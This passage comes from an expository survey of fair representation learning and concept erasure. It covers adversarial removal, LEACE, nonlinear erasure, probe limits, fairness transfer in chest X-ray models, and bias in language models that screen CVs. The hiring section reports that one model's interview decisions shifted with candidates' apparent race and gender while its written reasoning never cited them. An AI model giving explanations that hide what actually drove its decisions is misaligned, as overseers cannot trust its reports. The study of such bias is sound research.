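Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). When they trained a fresh classifier on the finished representations, it recovered demographic attributes that the training adversary could no longer detect. The fresh classifier has an easier task than the adversary, which has to learn while the encoder keeps changing in response to it. Once the encoder is frozen, a new classifier can train for as long as it needs.

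Even a classifier of the same design as the adversary can recover the attribute. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that such a classifier could not predict the sensitive attribute at all from representations made by earlier adversarial methods until they were given standard scaling, which subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation. Scaling cannot add information, so the representations must already have contained information about the attribute. The encoder may have shrunk the differences that reveal the attribute until they were too small for a classifier to learn from with ordinary training.

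*MMD-B-Fair* (2022) reports that classifiers predicted the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy from representations made by the method of Madras and colleagues, even with strong fairness settings. In Madras and colleagues' own tests on insurance data, a probe had barely beaten guessing.

Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, had a similar problem. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from them and concluded that the methods mostly hid it. Both methods substantially reduced the bias as their designers had defined it, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. Suppose an engineer edits "nurse" until it is as close to "he" as to "she". If it stays close to "receptionist" and other words stereotyped as female, a classifier can still infer the stereotype from those words.

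### A large re-test

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Many neural networks are one-to-one, meaning that they never give two different inputs the same representation. If a network is one-to-one and uses no randomness, then

I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

If the input X can in principle be recovered from the representation Z, then Z contains exactly as much information about the group as X does. This follows from applying the data-processing inequality twice. Z is computed from X, so Z cannot contain more information about the group than X, and X can be computed from Z, so X cannot contain more than Z. A network that produces such a representation may make the attribute harder to find, but it does not remove any of the information about it.

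The theorem covers networks with common activation functions such as the sigmoid, even when Z has fewer numbers than X. But the proof assumes that the network never gives two different inputs the same Z. This assumption fails if, for example, the weights on the column for sex are zero, because people who differ only in sex then get the same Z. On a finite dataset, though, ordinary training is unlikely to arrive at weights that give people with different inputs exactly the same Z.

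Cerrato and colleagues list several ways around the theorem: adding random noise, rounding Z to a few values, or using an activation function that maps different inputs to the same output, such as ReLU. The reversible encoders of Balunović and colleagues also avoid the theorem, because each group has its own encoder and people from different groups can therefore receive the same Z.

Cerrato and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice by testing eight methods on six datasets. They trained their probes with automated machine learning, which searches over types of model, their settings and ways of preparing the data. Earlier researchers had typically trained a few classifiers of their own choice. The study involved about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of the automated search. Cerrato and colleagues concluded that methods without randomness or rounding have serious problems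 removing sensitive information, but can look fair at first glance.

This undermines the main reason for using these methods. Cerrato and colleagues argue that an engineer who only wants fair decisions on one task has simpler and better understood options. In their view, a fair representation's unique advantage is that a regulator can give it to someone else, and that advantage depends on the attribute being gone.

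### Linear erasure

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe an influential early method of concept erasure, iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It repeats two steps until no linear classifier beats guessing:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict A from Z, and call its weights w.
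2. Remove the direction w from every representation: Z ← Z − (w·Z / ‖w‖²)·w

Each round may also remove information about the main task, because w can include task features, as Kumar and colleagues showed.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the loop with a single formula. It makes the average representation the same in both groups:

E[Z̃ | A = 0] = E[Z̃ | A = 1]

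A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in Z̃, so equal averages give both groups the same average score, whatever the weights. For the usual convex training losses, a score that varies around the same average in both groups does no better than a constant. Training therefore gains nothing from using Z̃. For two groups, the formula is

Z̃ = Z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(Z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the overall average of Z, Σ is its covariance matrix and δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The fraction measures how far a person's representation leans towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. Of all linear edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the representations least, measured by squared distance. Engineers need group labels to calculate δ, but can then edit a new person's representation without knowing the person's group. The subtraction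 that Kim and colleagues used on X-rays requires knowing each person's group.

LEACE does well on the earlier example of four kinds of patient, in which removing a widest-margin probe's direction damaged the illness score. The groups' averages differ only in the group score, by 4, and the formula works out to

new group score = −(illness score), new illness score = illness score

Ill patients now have the same representation in both groups, as do healthy patients, and the disease model is still always right. This works because illness is equally common in the two groups. If illness were more common in one group, the average illness scores would differ too, and LEACE would have to change them.

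LEACE does nothing on the two-digit example, because both digits average 0.5 in each group and the condition already holds. Yet anyone who compares the digits can tell the group. The method's main limitation is that its guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only the training loss, not accuracy. Suppose Z is a single number that equals 0 for everyone in group 0, −1 for 90% of group 1 and 9 for the rest of group 1. Z averages 0 in both groups, so ordinary training gives it no weight. But guessing "group 1" whenever Z is below −0.5 is correct for 90% of group 1 and all of group 0.

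### Erasing age, race and sex from X-ray models

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied LEACE to the representations of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They used X-rays of 15,000 patients from the CheXpert collection and erased sex, race and age together. The table gives the AUC of their probes before and after erasure. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with one hidden layer.

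| Model | Probe | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.893 → 0.564 |
| BiomedCLIP | Nonlinear | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO | Nonlinear | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

The nonlinear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly in RAD-DINO. Linear probes also still had some success, perhaps because the team fitted LEACE to individual X-rays but ran the probes on each patient's average.

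A probe's AUC sets a minimum for Δ, the statistical distance between the groups, because

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − Δ)²/2

An AUC of 0.994 requires a Δ of at least 0.89. A hostile vendor could therefore use the edited RAD-DINO representation to build a classifier whose positive rates for men and women differ by about 89 percentage points.

The result was more encouraging for a vendor who only wants accurate diagnoses. Askari and Golnari trained small neural networks on the edited representations to detect findings, and measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a network labels an X-ray "no finding" when it does show one. Before erasure, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.167 to 0.054 on BiomedCLIP, but only from 0.136 to 0.101 on RAD-DINO. The AUC for findings dropped by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

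After erasure, the nonlinear probe for age had an AUC of 0.561 on BiomedCLIP and 0.692 on RAD-DINO. The improvement was larger for BiomedCLIP, where less information about age remained, but with only two models this relationship may be a coincidence.

Other groups benefited less clearly. On BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from being underdiagnosed slightly less often than the reference group (−0.027) to slightly more often (0.035). The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for that change included zero. All these figures are averages of three runs. The team also fitted LEACE on the test patients, which a hospital could not do with patients it has not yet seen.

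### Nonlinear erasure

To defend against nonlinear classifiers, an engineer has to match the groups' whole distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Louizos and colleagues used in 2015, can detect differences between groups with the same average. In the two-digit example, the averages are identical, but the MMD is (1 − e^(−γ))², or 0.40 when γ is 1. It is above zero because two people from the same group differ in both digits or in neither, while two people from different groups differ in exactly one.

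Three recent methods penalize the MMD or a close relative, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures whether people with similar representations tend to share a group. For two groups, it is essentially the MMD multiplied by a constant. The methods differ mainly in how they edit Z and what they do to preserve its other information.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep only r directions of Z, chosen to make the MMD between the groups small. Keeping fewer directions gives stronger erasure but loses more information. They got better results by applying a version of LEACE first, because minimizing the MMD does not reliably match the groups' averages.

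Akbari and colleagues pass the representation through a series of small neural networks. Each is trained so that its output has low HSIC with the group and high HSIC with the original representation. If labels for the main task are available, the training also rewards dependence on them. After each network, the method selects functions of the output that are uncorrelated with the group and preserve as much other information as possible, and these become the next network's input. Earlier kernel methods applied linear erasure after a fixed nonlinear transformation, so a classifier that was nonlinear in the transformed space might still recover the group.

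Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder and a decoder. As in the model of Louizos and colleagues, the decoder receives the group along with Z when it reconstructs the original representation X. Their loss is

L = (reconstruction error) + λ·HSIC(Z, A)

If reconstruction is perfect and the representation Z is exactly independent of the group A, Z keeps H(X | A) bits about X, which is the most it can keep under perfect erasure. The proof assumes that X combines the group with other information unrelated to it. Training on real data may not reach this ideal result.

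All three teams tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The language model BERT first turned each biography into a list of 768 numbers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes for gender and classifiers for profession. The figures for Akbari and colleagues' method come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

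| Representation | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 directions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 directions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Akbari and colleagues, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Akbari and colleagues, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Simai and colleagues, three kinds of probe | 54.3 to 56.8 | 73.3 to 75.4 |

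Always guessing "male" would be right for about 54% of the biographies. Simai and colleagues reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to within about 3 points of that baseline while losing only 5 to 7 points of accuracy on profession. Their results are not exactly comparable with Saillenfest and Lemberger's, because Saillenfest and Lemberger used a simpler kind of neural network as their probe, which may have missed some information about gender. Simai and colleagues also reported only the best trade-off from five training runs.

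Erasure was less complete in other experiments. On representations from the language model LLaMA, Simai and colleagues kept about 81% accuracy on profession, but a probe still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time. On a set of tweets divided equally between two dialects, used as a proxy for race, the best probe identified the dialect 57.3% of the time.

### What erasure costs

The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the group and the outcome are linked. Akbari and colleagues varied this link in a dataset of happy and sad tweets. African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones in the most skewed version, and half of each in the balanced version. The table shows the percentage accuracy of sentiment predictions at different stages of erasure.

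| Accuracy of the race probe | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy by less than a point when the two were not linked, but by almost 15 points when the link was strongest, leaving the classifier not much better than chance. Reducing the probe's accuracy to 75% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than 2 points in every version. In the 80% split, each further 10-point reduction in the probe's accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy by more than 6 points.

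Simai and colleagues varied the strength of the link on artificial data, where they knew which parts of X were related to the attribute. Their probe stayed at chance at every strength. As the link grew stronger, the related part became gradually harder to recover, while the unrelated parts were almost fully preserved.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the original model. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from DeepSeek's representations of the biographies, using profession labels to guide the erasure, accuracy on profession fell only mildly. It fell much more with BERT's representations of the same biographies. A large loss on one model may therefore come from how that model mixes gender and profession together, and does not show that the two are inseparable in the data.

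### What a failed probe can prove

A successful probe proves, up to sampling error, that the attribute is recoverable. If a probe fails, the attribute may still be recoverable with a different kind of classifier, a different training method or more data.

In one test, Akbari and colleagues edited the biographies with a single larger network instead of their usual series. Neural-network probes then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. When the team reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The neural networks had failed at first because the representation was hard to train on. Akbari and colleagues now report the best result from three neural-network probes and seven support vector machines.

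The choice of score can also hide what a probe has learned. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) reports that apparent gains in invariance became very small when probes were scored by AUC. Most earlier studies had compared a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group. Suppose that group 0 has 900 people and group 1 has 100, and that Z marks 90 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1. Most marked people are still in group 0, so a probe that uses Z can't be more accurate than always guessing group 0, even though its AUC is 0.70 (chance is 0.5).

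Larger samples can reveal a dependence that smaller ones miss. Simai and colleagues used a permutation test, which checks whether the HSIC between Z and the group is larger than it would be with shuffled group labels. They ran it on 20 samples of tweets with a false alarm rate of 5%, so if there were no dependence, the test would still detect one in about one sample in 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected a dependence. With 5,000, it detected one in 13 of 20 samples on one task and 10 of 20 on another. Their method had made the attribute much harder to detect without removing it completely. *MMD-B-Fair* likewise found tests of this general type far more sensitive than a classifier's accuracy.

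A hostile user may also know how the engineer edited the representation, and can then undo a reversible edit before training a probe. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with toxicity instead of a sensitive attribute. After one reversible edit, a probe distinguished a language model's representations of toxic prompts from those of harmless ones 71.3% of the time. When they undid the edit, accuracy was 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the unedited representations.

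If several strong probes all fail to recover the attribute, that is useful evidence that ordinary users will fail too, since they will probably train similar classifiers on similar amounts of data. But protection against a determined attacker requires an upper limit on Δ, which failed probes cannot provide. Balunović and colleagues calculated such a limit from estimated densities.

A simpler option is to let Z take only a few values, one of the ways around Cerrato and colleagues' theorem. The designer can then estimate Δ by counting how many people in each group receive each value:

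Δ = ½·Σ_z | Pr(Z = z | A = 0) − Pr(Z = z | A = 1) |

For code M in the clinic, the counts are 200 and 800 in both groups, so Δ is 0 for those patients and no probe is needed. But a code with k values carries at most log₂ k bits, or 4 bits for 16 values. That may be enough for one known task, but it leaves little for the unknown future tasks that motivated fair representations.

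## Whether fairness gained by removal carries over to new data

A failed probe, or a count like the one for code M, describes the people in one dataset, but hospitals and employers use the model on other people and in other settings. Researchers have tested whether the fairness gained by removal carries over in medical imaging and in hiring, with different results.

### What changes between two hospitals

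Most proofs about new populations assume that only one thing changes, such as the base rates. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues checked this assumption on two real medical tasks in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). For the first, they trained a network on 12,024 cases from a US service to recognize skin conditions, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

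To find out what had changed, they drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect the disease, and all three affect the image. For each variable, they weighted the two datasets so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then tested whether its distribution still differed. The Colombian patients were older. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex. The images differed among people with the same age, sex and diagnosis, so even class-conditional invariance might not carry over.

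In the second case, the team predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on a hospital's general units and adjusted its predictions until age groups had equal error rates. In those units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the same hospital's cardiac units, the adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4. Before the adjustment, the model had worked less well for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but better for them in the cardiac units. A correction that helped them in the general units could therefore give them an undue advantage in the cardiac units. The adjustment changed only the model's predictions, so the risk it shows applies to any local correction, not just to removal from the representation.

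Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, found that fairness practices were similarly fragile on tabular data. They inferred causal diagrams from datasets such as Adult. The data often didn't determine which way an arrow should point, for example between gender and occupation, so they generated a dataset from each version of the diagram and tried the same fairness practice on both. Deleting the sensitive column could help in one dataset and fail in the other, even though the two were similar. Two well-known methods of adjusting predictions after training were not robust in most cases.

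### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested removal directly in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and tested them on five other collections, one from California, two from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. The networks covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The six methods were ordinary training, two that gave more weight to neglected groups, one that trained the encoder against an adversary, one that did so within each outcome, and one that averaged the network's weights during training.

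The team measured fairness by the difference between two groups in how often a network missed a disease or labelled an ill patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over reached 30 percentage points on one task.

Networks that encoded more about the group were usually less fair. The correlation between probe AUC and the fairness gap was 0.82 for age in recognizing healthy patients, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. However, a training method that reduced both encoding and unfairness would produce the same correlation even if neither caused the other.

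Removal could also reduce unfairness on other patients from the Boston hospital. Ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the two age groups in the rate of missed cases. Adversarial training and one of the methods that reweighted groups could each close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But among networks that recognized healthy patients, those with smaller gaps in missed illness had lower average precision and larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the gap in missed illness and the difference in calibration error ranged from −0.45 for sex combined with race to −0.85 for age.

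The networks that were most accurate in Boston tended to remain the most accurate at the other hospitals, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation was 0.98. In five combinations it was negative, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. Fairness in Boston was therefore a reasonable guide in only half of the combinations. The correlations measure how well the networks' fairness ranking held at the other hospitals, not how large the gaps were there.

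A simple identity shows why closing the gap at home may not be enough:

new gap = old gap + (rise in women's error rate) − (rise in men's error rate)

One network, trained in California to recognize healthy patients, had almost the same error rate for ill men and ill women there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Removing sex from the network's representation in California could have narrowed the gap there only slightly, because it was already close to zero.

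Jones and colleagues added one known bias to their training images and then tested on images without it. Real hospitals differ in more ways. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between hospitals in the images and in how common each diagnosis was. They found both differences within most groups too. Some significant fairness gaps remained even when they balanced a test set by age, race and disease prevalence, so unequal prevalence was not the only cause.

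### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Engineers often have to choose a model using only data from the old hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing so, considering only networks with an AUC close to that of the best ordinary network. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen network's fairness gap at the new hospital exceeded the smallest gap achievable there, and averaged this over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

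Choosing the network whose representation revealed the least about the group led to fairer results elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. When the fairest Boston network was chosen from each training method, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap elsewhere. This is the strongest evidence that removal can help in a real new population, even though fairness in the original population often fails to transfer.

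The reported P values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, make this evidence look more certain than it is. The team appears to have computed them from 1,000 random resamples of the results, and drawing more resamples can make such a P value arbitrarily small. The evidence consists of 42 combinations, many of which share the same patients. Another limitation is that the probe was a logistic regression, so the best rule selects representations from which a linear classifier can predict little about the sensitive attribute.

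The result is also consistent with aiming to reduce encoding rather than remove it completely. Parikh and colleagues report that every ordinary model in their experiments encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required. A rule that favours low encoding may work because it avoids this excess, not because the ideal amount is zero. Their X-ray tests used a single collection, so they do not show what happens at another hospital. Yang and colleagues do not recommend complete removal either. They think that where an attribute directly affects a disease, a model's reliance on it should match the true effect.

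Other medical evidence is more limited. The systematic review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* describes a comparison of ten mitigation methods on nine medical datasets, where no method was significantly better than the baseline. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), only 27 of 78 studies in that field tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy at those centres fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 studies compared results across groups of mothers, and none validated a remedy prospectively.

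*FairGen* (2026) instead generates synthetic medical images that represent demographic groups more evenly. On three external datasets, its accuracy remained competitive, but it did better on some fairness measures than on others.

### Language models that screen CVs

In hiring, researchers can change a candidate's apparent group and almost nothing else. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real CVs of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked language models whether to interview the candidate and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same CVs.

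Earlier researchers had found that such instructions almost eliminate bias, and Karvonen and Marks found the same with simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include. Some prompts gave the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The race gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

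Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also required the top 10%. Deleting the passages about diversity from the description made little difference.

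The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent group, but its explanations never gave race or gender as a factor.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal activations of four models whose weights anyone can download. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each word or piece of a word, so they play the role of Z. The method, affine concept editing, has four steps. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer, with one direction for race and one for gender:

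1. Run the model on artificial prompts about people from each group, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. Whenever the model reads a CV, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

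Suppose the two averages lie at 2 and 4 along u. The midpoint b is then 3, and the edit moves every activation to 3 along u without changing its components perpendicular to u. Setting the position to 0 instead worked in early trials on two of the models, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This edit can leave the attribute recoverable. Because of the division in step 2, u may not point exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the averages can still differ in other directions. LEACE would prevent this. Karvonen and Marks wanted only to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, and they largely succeeded. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, across different companies and instructions. They found the directions using artificial prompts and tested the edit on real CVs, so it carried over to a new kind of text.

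The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

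With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. Correcting bias can hardly explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, treating every candidate like the most favoured group would raise the average by about 12. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone, an effect that the gap between groups does not measure.

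They also tested an indirect cue by adding a line to anonymized CVs about membership in a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White, of broadly similar standing and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit to the models greatly reduced this preference. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but an edit built from explicit signs of race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on those.

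Other edits have generalized less well. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed about half of the race bias in two small models, but their edit worked poorly with new prompt templates, much as Shan and Mueller's did. Such edits also require access to the model's activations, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have.

### When the bias changes direction

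Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for biases without deciding in advance which ones to test. A language model read sample applications and proposed features that might affect decisions. Their program then produced two versions of each application that differed in one of these features. The program reported a feature if changing it significantly changed decisions and the tested model rarely gave it as a reason. The team tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and reused Karvonen and Marks's CVs for hiring.

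All 22 reported gender biases favoured women, and all 21 reported biases of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Many of these results come from variants of the same test. The 22 gender results come from 13 of the 21 model-task pairings, and four concern Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions. The effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 points, smaller than Karvonen and Marks's largest gaps, possibly because all the models reasoned before answering. The team uses "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions and does not judge whether a given effect is unfair.

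The models in that study date from 2025. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of mid-2026, using 24,024 paired job postings per model to test for racial bias. They found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations of models. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names.

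A correction fitted to an older model can make a newer one less fair. Suppose the old model would select 40% of men and 35% of women for interview, and the employer lowers the threshold for women until the rates match. If the new model would select 40% of men and 44% of women without this change, keeping the lower threshold for women widens the gap.

The midpoint edit avoids this problem because it moves both groups to the same position, whichever one the model favours. But u and b describe positions in one model's activations and do not apply to another's. An engineer has to recalculate them for each new model, then remeasure the remaining bias and the loss of ability. The loss on MMLU ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points among just four models. Gao and colleagues' measurements of bias in newer models do not show whether the edit would remove it.

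An edit also targets only the attributes someone chose. In the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemma-3 27B's approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when applicants seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points higher when they wrote formally. Both features could be proxies for ethnicity or class, and an edit targeting race and gender might not affect either feature.

### Why hospitals and hiring give different answers

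The two lines of research tested different kinds of change. Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt but kept the same candidates. Their edit keeps working as long as the model represents race and gender in roughly the same way, and adding a paragraph about the company apparently does not change that representation much. At a new hospital, the patients, the equipment and the way doctors record diagnoses can all change at once. Even a network that ignores sex completely can become less accurate for women if women's images change more than men's.

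The measures differ too. The hiring measure is zero whenever a model accepts both versions of a CV equally often, whether or not those decisions are correct. Yang and colleagues counted errors against recorded diagnoses, and error rates can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to group information in Z, such as less careful records for one group. A hiring model could score zero on the hiring measure and still reject more good candidates from one group. If it penalized career breaks, for example, it would penalize both versions of each CV equally, but more of the real applicants with such breaks might be women.

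A name has no bearing on whether someone can do an IT job, so a model loses nothing relevant by ignoring it. Each CV also appears in a version for every group, so the groups have identical qualifications. Removing an attribute reduces accuracy least under these conditions. X-rays do not meet them, because age is related to many diseases.

A hiring test comparable to the X-ray study would follow real applicants to several employers and count the model's errors by comparing its predictions with how well people later did the job. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, so this test would be much harder to run than one that swaps the names on a CV.

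## What invariance implies for fair treatment

A model can accept two groups at the same rate and still make very different mistakes about them. Code M in the clinic example has demographic parity, but all 100 of the ill people it misses are in group 1 and all 100 of its false alarms are in group 2. The people it misses in group 1, where illness is more common, go without treatment, while the people it wrongly flags in group 2 get unnecessary follow-up tests. If a missed illness does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, group 1 bears ten times as much harm as group 2.

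Another code with parity would distribute the harm differently. Suppose the clinic flags the same share q of each group and always starts with the ill. For any q between 10% and 30%,

errors = (300 − 1,000q) missed in group 1 + (1,000q − 100) false alarms in group 2 = 200

At 10%, the clinic misses 200 ill people in group 1 and raises no false alarms. At 30%, it finds every ill person but wrongly flags 200 healthy people in group 2. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so requiring only invariance and accuracy does not determine who is harmed.

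A flag from code M is also less reliable in group 2 than in group 1. Parikh and colleagues measured the difference between groups in how often a positive prediction is right. Marginal invariance raised this difference from 27 to 63 percentage points on the Dutch census data and from 8 to 16 on X-rays with edema.

### When equal rates are the right aim

These error counts assume that the clinic's records are correct. Suppose again that 300 people in group 2 are ill but doctors recorded only 100 of them, this time at random. Suppose also that the X-ray clearly shows both the illness and the patient's group. An ill person in group 2 then has only a one in three chance of a recorded diagnosis, so the model that best fits the records flags nobody in group 2. It misses all 300 ill people in that group but still scores 95% accuracy.

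Under demographic parity, the best fit to the records is to flag 30% of each group. This finds all 600 ill people, though its accuracy against the records is only 90%. An encoder that discarded the signs of group membership would also succeed, because two thirds of all ill patients have a recorded diagnosis.

Equalized odds does not protect against this, because a model that reproduced the records perfectly would satisfy it and repeat every omission the doctors made. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that Wachter and colleagues call such criteria "bias-preserving". Calibration by group has the same weakness, since a score calibrated to these records gives an ill person in group 2 a risk of one in three. Of the three criteria, only demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome.

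People can also want equal rates when the records are accurate. If lenders refused to serve a neighbourhood for decades, its residents may really be more likely to default, and further refusals would prolong the damage. Petersen and colleagues accept that parity may be desirable when someone has to share out scarce resources or decide which patients to treat first.

The example assumes that the true base rates are equal and that the records still rank people correctly within each group. Suppose instead that the 200 ill people whom the doctors overlooked were exactly those who spoke little English, and that the model could detect this. The model would give them the same low score as healthy people. Flagging 30% of group 2 would then mean flagging the 100 recorded patients and 200 others more or less at random. The number flagged would equal the number of ill people, 300, but only about 144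 of those flagged would be ill.

*Fairness Through Awareness* proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual and group fairness need not conflict in principle, and that users should consider where the unfairness in a particular setting comes from. In the clinic, two people without a recorded diagnosis may not be similar if doctors examined one of them less carefully.

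### Levelling down

Even when equality is a reasonable aim, a model can reach it by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

Suppose the original records are right and the clinic wants to turn code M's flags into decisions with equalized odds. The method of Hardt and colleagues allows a different rule for each group and some randomness. Under the most accurate solution, the clinic flags a random 9 in 13 of the people in group 2 whose digit is 1. In group 1, it flags everyone whose digit is 1 and a random 1 in 13 of the rest. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 8%. But the clinic now misses about 31 ill people in group 2, where it had missed none, and finds only 8 more in group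 1.

Zietlow and colleagues found levelling down in real networks. They tested existing fairness methods on celebrity photographs (CelebA), with sex as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over 13 prediction tasks. One method used adversarial training to remove sex from the representation. Others oversampled some images or penalized unequal error rates. All the methods lowered accuracy for both sexes compared with the same network without a fairness method.

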